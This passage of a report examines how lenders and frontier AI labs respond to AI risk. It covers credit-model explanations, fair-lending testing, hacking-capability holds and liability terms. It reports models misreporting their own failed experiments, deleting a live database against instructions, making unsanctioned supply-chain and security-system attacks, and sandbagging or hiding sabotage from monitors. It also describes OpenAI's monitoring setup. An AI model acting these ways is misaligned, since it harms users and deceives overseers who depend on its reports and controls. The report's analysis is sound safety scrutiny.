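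Different methods can also give the same applicant different reasons, partly because each compares the applicant with a group of people, and the groups can differ. In a simple hypothetical model, risk rises by 0.1 points for each percentage point of the credit limit in use and falls by 0.4 points for each year of credit history. An applicant uses 60% of the limit and has four years of history. Approved applicants average 20% and eight years, so compared with them, the applicant's credit use adds 4 points and short history adds 1.6. All applicants average 50% and seven years, so compared with that group, credit use adds 1 point and short history adds 1.2. The main reason changes from credit use to short history, although the model and the applicant are the same. Federal guidance permits more than one comparison group. Many lenders use approved applicants, and some measure the distance from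 the best possible score.

Overlapping inputs cause further disagreement. If a tool lowers an applicant's debt but leaves the ratio of debt to income unchanged, it tests an applicant who couldn't exist. Some tools group related inputs to handle this, while others don't. Two accurate tools can therefore disagree, which makes it hard for an applicant to show that a particular reason is wrong.

### What lenders built to explain their models

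Some lenders avoid much of the problem by restricting how many of a model's inputs can interact, or by requiring predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. People often call these models inherently interpretable, though their mathematics can still be complicated. The limits sometimes reduce accuracy. For example, a customer who almost never uses credit and one who has used nearly all of it may both be riskier than someone in between. A model that must treat more use as worse would underestimate the first customer's risk, and a notice giving "credit use too high" as the reason would mislead that customer.

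Other lenders allow a more complex model and apply an explanation tool afterwards. Early attempts often failed. Some companies built a second, simpler model to imitate the first and then explained the simpler one. FinRegLab says lenders should no longer use this method for refusal notices, because it can't accurately measure what mattered in the real model. This resembles the flattering demonstration in the incentive model, because applicants received specific reasons but couldn't know that those reasons described a different model.

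FinRegLab and Stanford economists tested explanation tools more directly. They changed the inputs that each tool identified as important, then measured how much and in which direction the credit scores moved. They judged the tools on accuracy, consistency and usefulness across several types of model. Many tools based on Shapley values did well, but some other tools could not reliably find the inputs that drove an individual's score. A lender that bought a tool without testing it could have sent inaccurate notices in good faith.

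FinRegLab's 2026 framework adapts this test for everyday use. The lender takes a refused applicant and replaces all the values behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen good applicant. If late card payments, for example, were the main reason, the score should improve and that reason should drop down the list. Changing related values together, and taking them from a real person, avoids most of the impossible combinations. The lender can also test the reasons left off the notice, to see whether fixing any of them would have helped more. The test isn't proof, because risk may still show up in inputs that weren't replaced.

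This work can reduce harm as well as satisfy the law. Someone who never had a student loan can get their record corrected if they learn that a lender refused them over a student loan default. Lenders benefit too, because a sudden change in the reasons a model produces may be an early sign that the applicants have changed or that the model's predictions are getting worse.

Lenders paid for most of this work through their own modelling and compliance staff, and some bought tools from vendors. They also relied on free software and on research by academics and a nonprofit. Banks contributed their experience to the 2026 framework through a working group that a federal bank regulator set up. This helped smaller banks that could not have done the research alone.

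### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A lender can accurately explain a refusal that is still unfair. American discrimination law has traditionally covered two kinds of conduct. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, including by using a close proxy for it. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate business need, unless another rule would serve that need with less harm. In credit scoring, a model that serves the same need with less harm is called a less discriminatory alternative.

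A common first measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.80. Lenders usually don't know an applicant's race on ordinary consumer loans, so testers estimate it, often from surnames and addresses.

If the gap between groups is large, developers build many versions of the model with different inputs and settings. They keep the versions that predict about as well as the original and narrow the gap without creating a new one for another group. In a newer method, adversarial debiasing, a second model checks the first model's results for group differences and provides feedback that reduces them. Machine learning makes these searches easier because a computer can generate far more alternatives than a person building scorecards by hand.

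The hard part is deciding what "about as well" means. Developers have usually tuned the original model for accuracy, so a fairer one often scores slightly lower on the same measure. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will seldom find an acceptable alternative.

### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart is the best public case because it let outsiders test a real lending model and publish the results. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* (2019) mentions that the CFPB had already given Upstart a no-action letter, which states that an agency does not intend to act against a company over a described practice. The letter reduced Upstart's legal risk but didn't settle whether the model discriminated. In an application for a no-action letter, Upstart (2020) explained that every loan on its platform helped train the shared model, and that partner lenders could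 keep the loans or pass them on to investors.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart charged similar applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. Senators wrote to Upstart and other companies the same month, and a review by Senator Warren's office found that companies' programmes for complying with fair lending law were often inadequate. Upstart soon stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and began using graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for colleges of that kind, Upstart treated the college as 10% above the overall average.

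Upstart made these changes before any outside testing began. In December 2020 it agreed with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020) required Upstart to sign the firm's contract itself, which suggests Upstart paid for at least part of the work. But the advocacy groups were also parties to the agreement, and the firm published findings that Upstart disliked.

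Relman Colfax found no individual input that was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not rule out proxies that the model had created by combining inputs. The firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants. The gap was large enough to require a search for alternative models, though the firm noted that this was not unusual among credit models. It identified an alternative that would have narrowed the gap and would probably have been viable. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the firm could only recommend that Upstart use the same method on later versions.

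#### The disagreement over accuracy

The two sides never agreed on how much less accurate a fairer model could be. To see why, suppose the original model scores 80.0 on a measure of accuracy, but could plausibly have scored anywhere from 79.0 to 81.0 on a different sample of loans. A fairer alternative scores 79.6, which is lower but within that range.

The monitor would accept the alternative because it falls within that range. Upstart would instead compare the two models on the same loans. An unusually difficult sample lowers both scores, so much of the random variation cancels out and the difference is easier to measure. If the difference is 0.4 points, give or take 0.2, Upstart would conclude that the alternative is less accurate and reject it.

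Upstart's method is better at detecting a small loss of accuracy, but a real loss can still be too small to matter. The problem with the monitor's range is that it narrows as the lender tests on more loans, so a lender with a lot of data would have to accept less loss than a lender with little, even if the money at stake on each loan was the same.

A better limit would be the drop in performance the lender already tolerates elsewhere. Relman Colfax gives the example of a lender whose developers accept a model as long as its performance drops by no more than 5% on later data. That lender would struggle to justify rejecting a smaller drop that came with fairer approvals. The monitor found that a potential alternative predicted default almost exactly as well as Upstart's model. Upstart's accuracy measure also counted how well the model predicted early repayment, which affects what investors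 earn.

Upstart replied that its business depends on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible, and that both are very sensitive to small losses of accuracy. That may well be true, but it also shows that investors' interests count for more than those of the people the model wrongly refuses, since only investors have money to withdraw if the model gets slightly worse.

#### What Upstart kept

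Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It improved the discrimination tests it runs before each model update and agreed to search for alternatives whenever the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.90. But it planned to use its newer and supposedly better search method only when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operational costs. Upstart reported in a joint statement on its website that its own approach could substantially reduce approval gaps, but the monitor did not check this.

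This was real work, and it probably would not have happened in the same form without the public criticism. Its weakness was that a bad result led only to a search, and Upstart alone decided whether the search had succeeded. Relman Colfax warned that even an elaborate testing system can become "window-dressing" if it rarely leads a lender to adopt a different model.

### Fairness claims and bought-in models

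After the monitor reported lower approval rates for Black applicants, Upstart called its model "one of the most fair and inclusive in the market", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Upstart was more open than most lenders, and it had a point that the gap was an industry-wide problem. But the monitor tested only Upstart's model, so its findings can't support a ranking against competitors, and the claim is safety marketing without comparable tests of their models.

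A lender that buys a model can't rely on such claims alone. FinRegLab explains that banks generally remain responsible for checking whether a vendor's model follows the rules, and that their staff need enough expertise to question the vendor's choices. A bank therefore can't escape its duties by outsourcing the model, but a vendor can leave much of the legal risk with its customers. A small bank that buys a model because it lacks specialists may be the least able to check it.

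Some lenders reduce the risk by using machine learning only to reconsider applicants whom the traditional model has refused. This lets them gain experience with the new model on a smaller group, and the new model can't add refusals. It can still approve loans that borrowers can't repay, so the lender has to watch the results closely.

### Earnest

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, had sent inaccurate refusal notices and had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

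One input was the average rate at which a college's former students defaulted on their loans. The state alleged that using this rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. An applicant with a perfect record could do worse because others who had attended the same college had defaulted. The risk was already recognized, since the CFPB had studied private lenders' use of this input in 2012.

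Earnest denied the allegations and said a reputable third party had found no evidence for them (Alix, 2025, *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*). The case was settled, so no court decided who was right. Earnest still agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies for its AI and report regularly to the state. Those changes matter more than the payment, which went to the state. If Earnest refused people unfairly, many of them probably never found out.

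### How the rules changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, did the same in August.

The CFPB then amended the main federal rule on credit discrimination in April 2026. The amendment removed the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the amendment, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).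 The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026.

Lenders still have some reasons to test for discrimination. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the amendment leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

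The amendment may not survive either. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued over it on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

Bank supervisors also loosened their approach to models. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The FDIC said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew 1997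 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says the new guidance still covers a typical machine-learning credit model, but not generative AI or AI agents.

Lenders must still give refused applicants specific reasons, so the pressure to explain decisions has not eased as it has for discrimination testing and model checks. This gives researchers a useful comparison within the same lenders.

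The European Union chose a stricter approach. Its AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. It is therefore too early to judge whether they make lending safer.

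### Did lenders keep testing?

The best available evidence suggests that most banks did not stop testing immediately. In September 2025 Richard Andreano, a lawyer who advises mortgage lenders, told Alix that banks were generally keeping their fair lending policies. Mark Wuchte, a risk consultant, expected some to test less rigorously but most to continue. Both work for firms that sell advice on fair lending, and both spoke before the CFPB changed its rule. American Banker's *Efforts to curb disparate impact continue despite regulatory easing* also argues that the search for less discriminatory alternatives continues in housing finance, but it is an opinion piece.

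The reasons they gave are more informative than the predictions. They mentioned state enforcement, private lawsuits, damage to a bank's reputation and the chance that a later administration would examine what banks had done in the meantime. Banks that continue for those reasons are still under some of the original pressure, so their behaviour can't show that they would do the work voluntarily.

A lawsuit in New Jersey suggests that the law affects how much testing lenders do. In December 2025 the state adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026 (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argued that every member lending in the state must now spend money checking whether its underwriting, pricing and servicing produce uneven results.

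If all its members had already been doing this thoroughly, the rule would have added little cost. But a plaintiff has good reason to exaggerate a rule's cost, and part of the expense may come from New Jersey's particular requirements. The association's more serious objection is that the rule pushes lenders to consider race when federal law forbids it. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero described it.

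Nobody outside the lenders can yet measure whether testing has declined. Mortgage lenders must publish data on applications and borrowers' race, so researchers can track racial gaps in approvals. Researchers have no similar public data on personal loans, car loans or credit cards. In May 2026 the CFPB also removed pricing and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. If discrimination gets worse in those markets, it may not show up in a lawsuit for years, or at all.

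### Judging lenders' response

Credit scoring fits the six-step test less well than driverless cars do, because the duty to explain refusals could hold back even a model that predicted well. The explanation work is therefore evidence of how firms respond to a specific legal requirement. They paid for the work, dropped methods that failed and developed tests that could expose a bad explanation. Lenders had to explain every refusal, so they could not meet the duty by publishing a few favourable examples.

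Bad results can also delay a bank's model, since the people who check it are supposed to be independent of those who built it. Banks lose money on bad loans, so they have a financial reason to keep most of these checks even under the looser guidance. That reason doesn't apply to discrimination tests. At Upstart, lenders and investors had an interest in accuracy, which a fairer model might have reduced, while the approval gap harmed applicants who had no part in the decision.

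No one independent has shown that the testing led to fairer lending. Relman Colfax measured a gap and found a way to narrow it, but did not measure the effect of Upstart's later changes. The number of good borrowers who got loans because of such tests would be much better evidence than the number of tests. A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and recording how many repaid. It would lose money on bad loans, which may be why it would need a regulator's encouragement.

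The clearest way to measure the law's effect may be to compare a mortgage lender's approval gaps in New Jersey with its gaps in states that have no such rule, before and after the federal change. If the gaps widen only where the rules are weaker, legal pressure was probably a major reason they hadn't widened earlier. If the gaps stay the same everywhere, lenders may have kept testing by choice, or they may be using one national model that has to meet the strictest state's rules.

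## Frontier labs: what has been held back and what work followed

A frontier lab sells one general-purpose model for thousands of uses, so no single distrustful buyer can keep it off the market. Customers still withhold work they don't trust a model to do, and this most resembles the delays in radiology. Labs' own rules have caused more visible delays, but mainly over dangerous abilities rather than unreliability. Governments have intervened less often, and the clearest case, the June 2026 suspension of an Anthropic model, had little to do with reliability.

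### Work that customers keep for people

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave models tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, then graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a tight limit on the length of answers that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

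Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer who relied on benchmarks would have missed that difference. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check its own work is a weak safeguard.

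Models are improving quickly at paid work, from a low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the same model met every requirement in only 3% of tasks on a set of long office projects built from emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts.

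Averages like these don't measure how predictable a model is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes such as reworded instructions, and can predict when it is likely to fail. They scored the severity of failures separately, because an average can hide a rare but disastrous one. To measure consistency, they ran each task several times and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs in which the agent succeeded.

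Suppose two agents each succeed in half their runs. One always completes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other has a 50% chance on every task and scores 0. A customer can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent, but has to check everything the other one does.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. Models from all the leading developers scored about the same, so a customer could not get a much more reliable agent by switching developers. The study predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* counts a task as solved only if a model succeeds in all five runs. Fable 5 solved 57.8% of tasks this way, and the next best model, Opus 4.8, solved 50.1%. A model with a 90% chance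 of success on every run would meet this standard only 59% of the time.

### Why businesses use models that make mistakes

Businesses already let AI agents change code and manage databases. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent from Replit, a coding company, that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. People can have that concern and still use the product because its work is often easy to check.

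Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes and a model gets it wrong 40% of the time. If checking the model's work takes 10 minutes, the employee spends an average of 34 minutes per task, including 24 minutes redoing failed work, and saves 26 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 64 minutes, which is 4 minutes longer than doing the task without the model.

Epoch's own practice fits this pattern. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates chart-making. Anyone can quickly see whether a chart looks right, but checking a research plan may take nearly as long as writing one.

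A lab can therefore earn a lot from an unreliable model as long as its customers check the output, much as Tesla sold driver assistance years before its cars could drive themselves. Customers' distrust limits which tasks they give the model, but it seldom stops a release. It still gives labs a reason to reduce errors, particularly those that take a lot of work to check for.

### The work on false answers

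Language models sometimes produce confident, plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI staff, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and prove that

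error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each right date has 364 wrong ones, and δ is usually small after this stage too. The model can't infer a stranger's birthday from patterns in the text, so it is bad at sorting valid statements from false ones, and its error rate must be high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

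Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead lost c points, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

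Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, and they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would be enough. Their argument implies that a lab whose model admits what it doesn't know may fall in the public rankings, even though customers would find the model easier to trust. In the incentive model, a high ranking is a flattering demonstration, and the lab may have to give up some of it to reduce hallucinations.

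Researchers have since tried rewarding models during training for admitting what they don't know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's training aims include making models more honest about their own actions and limits.

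Simple false answers seem to have become less of a problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who used the model before its launch, wrote that its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. That is one experienced user's judgement, and Astra's report on its own failed runs suggests that some false answers have become harder to spot. A reader can check a birthday in seconds, but would have to examine Astra's experiment to discover that its finding was false. The improvement counts as real safety work where people act on the answers. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from customers' distrust, because a more capable model also gets more facts right.

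### Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Labs have held back their strongest models mainly because the models could be used for hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

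Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and has since kept a similar division between the public and selected users. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that in November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with safeguards on all its paid plans but kept the version without them, an "unguarded Mythos twin", for vetted groups.

This kind of restriction protects people only until another lab catches up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the same simulated attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, a lab can't avoid the problem just by not teaching its models to hack. Restricting a model can still give defenders some time to fix their systems.

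The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so general progress added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. This step still matters because Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the company's monitoring. But they can also train it further and may be able to restore some of the missing knowledge.

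### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI has published the most detail about a delay. Its *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of a model rated "High" for a dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" model needs such safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

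In summer 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test run by OpenAI. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development and had not been involved in the break-in.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused work for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release that used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. It also stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules, and held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after its first announcement.

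The safeguards covered both criminals using the model and the model acting without permission. OpenAI isolated model-written code from the internet and from its other networks. It also ran detectors on every token (a small piece of text) that models produced during training and tests that involved tools. The detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated reviewers, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

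OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking features. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits also block some legitimate work by people trying to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Who ran it |
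|---|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests designed to get past its rules | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Tried to attack nearby security systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Solved "hard" hacking challenges | 17% | 39% | Irregular |
| Broke into AISI's hardest simulated network | Never | All 11 completed runs | AISI |

The third row comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. The outside results in the table measure how dangerous the model could be, while the figures on how well it behaves come from OpenAI itself.

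The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 36% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including monitoring across several conversations for users it considers high-risk. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't measure how often a determined criminal would succeed.

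#### What AISI found

AISI supported OpenAI's Critical rating in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had attacked and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November with the same rating, broke in on all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

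AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI was right to worry about the models, but it can't show whether the safeguards work.

Another AISI test raises doubts about how Astra behaves. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model to date, and in OpenAI's own tests it never tried to attack the surrounding security systems. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services the target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, since a model may respect boundaries in some situations but not others, which is why a perfect score on a developer's own test isn't enough.

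OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) reports another weakness, which is that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. Much of the new monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning, so it may be least useful if a model tries to hide something.

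### What the labs spend

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This is one of the few figures any lab has published for the resources a safety measure requires. The percentage is relative to the monitored activity, not to OpenAI's total computing power. If that activity used 30% of the company's computing power, for example, the monitoring would use another 6%.

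OpenAI made a much broader promise in July 2023, when it pledged that over four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it never received the promised share. The pledge didn't make any product's release depend on the team getting that share. OpenAI now requires the monitoring before certain work with its strongest models can go ahead, so the monitoring has a better chance of lasting.

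Staff numbers are even scarcer, since only Z.ai gave the Future of Life Institute a figure. Without totals, outsiders can see that a lab has built a particular safeguard, but they can't tell whether safety work is growing as fast as the rest of the company.

Promises to stop have also weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A lab that stops alone may lose customers and talented staff to a rival that continues, and GPT-5.5's results show how quickly another lab can develop the ability that the first one held back. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the lab, so dropping the commitments removed a protection for those cases. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview after the change, though restricting one model while selling others is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development.

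Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, changed direction too. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that the team would shift from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, but tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were already the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on its products. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

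The new direction makes the research more likely to protect somebody soon. But some dangers may take longer than 18 months to understand. Akash replied to Aschenbrenner that labs have little commercial reason to work on speculative problems, and a shorter deadline makes them more likely to put those problems off.

### Applying the six-step test to GPT-6 Astra

Only part of Astra's delay concerned reliability. OpenAI worried that the wrong person could use the model's hacking ability to do harm, which has nothing to do with customers doubting its work. AISI's later results make that worry credible. After the Hugging Face incident, the company also wanted better evidence that its agents would stay within their instructions, which is a question of reliability. OpenAI gave both reasons together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay each one caused.

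The delay gave OpenAI time to work on isolation, monitoring and training, which it uses in the product or in developing it. This is safety work even if some of it fails. Its benefit is harder to measure because OpenAI mostly compared Astra with Sol, an older model. Testing Astra with and without each safeguard would show each one's effect much better.

Bad results led OpenAI to pause training and keep one large run waiting for weeks. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its safety advisory group, and Astra was released despite the finding that it was harder to monitor. OpenAI decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough, as Waymo does with its software updates.

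If a criminal gets past the safeguards, the company whose network they attack bears the immediate loss, even if it later recovers money in court. Security staff also lose out when they can't use Astra's full abilities to repair their systems. The best measure of success would be an independent count of real attacks that used the model, compared with how widely people use it. AISI's simulations are useful and independent of OpenAI, but they don't count real attacks.

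OpenAI would probably have done some of this work anyway. It had published its framework in December 2023 and had strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February 2026. Customers also have good reason to want agents that follow instructions. The two-week pause and the stricter isolation came straight after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, and that incident probably did more to cause them than any fear of losing sales.

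## Frontier labs: contracts, insurance, lawsuits and safety claims

People who let an AI agent use their email, files and bank card usually agree to take responsibility for what it does with them. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, users accept responsibility for agents' actions and purchases and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task". Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users take responsibility for all "Actions" and agree not to rely on them without checking. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* terms for small businesses make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything they do.

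These terms put the customer in much the same position as the driver of a Level 2 car. Oversight prevents some mistakes, but people buy agents so they can do other things while the agent works. An agent that runs overnight saves little time if someone has to follow every step.

### What the labs will pay for

The labs also limit what they will pay when they are at fault. The table draws on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, Google Cloud's terms for unfinished products, and a copy of Google's liability limit for consumers from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms.

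| Customer | Most the lab will normally pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI consumer | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| Anthropic consumer | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| Google consumer | Fees paid or $200, whichever is more |
| OpenAI business | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic business | 12 months' fees |
| Google Cloud business using a preview | $25,000 or the contract's own limit, whichever is less |

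Suppose a company pays Anthropic $60,000 a year, and an agent wipes its ordering system. Staff spend $300,000 worth of time rebuilding it, and the company loses $1.7 million in profits. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and cap the rest at $60,000, so the company would recover at most 3% of its $2 million loss, and only if it could show that Anthropic was legally at fault.

Copyright claims are treated differently. If a publisher won $2 million from the same company because Claude's output had copied a book, Anthropic would normally pay all of it. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against intellectual property claims, and its cap doesn't apply to that promise. OpenAI makes a similar uncapped promise to businesses. Google Cloud offers two, one for claims about its training data and one for claims about what its models produce.

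The difference probably reflects what each side can control. A customer can't inspect the training data, so it can't easily tell whether a paragraph copies somebody's book. The lab chose the data and can license it or filter the output. An error in an ordering system depends much more on how the customer set up the agent, and the possible losses vary enormously between customers. Still, the copyright promises show that labs will accept a large and uncertain liability when customers care enough about it. Standard contracts don't yet give customers the same protection against ordinary mistakes.

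Some of the conditions could make failures rarer. OpenAI won't cover a copyright claim if the customer switched off or ignored its filters and safety features. Like a contract that makes a hospital calibrate its scanner, this condition gives the customer a reason to take an easy precaution.

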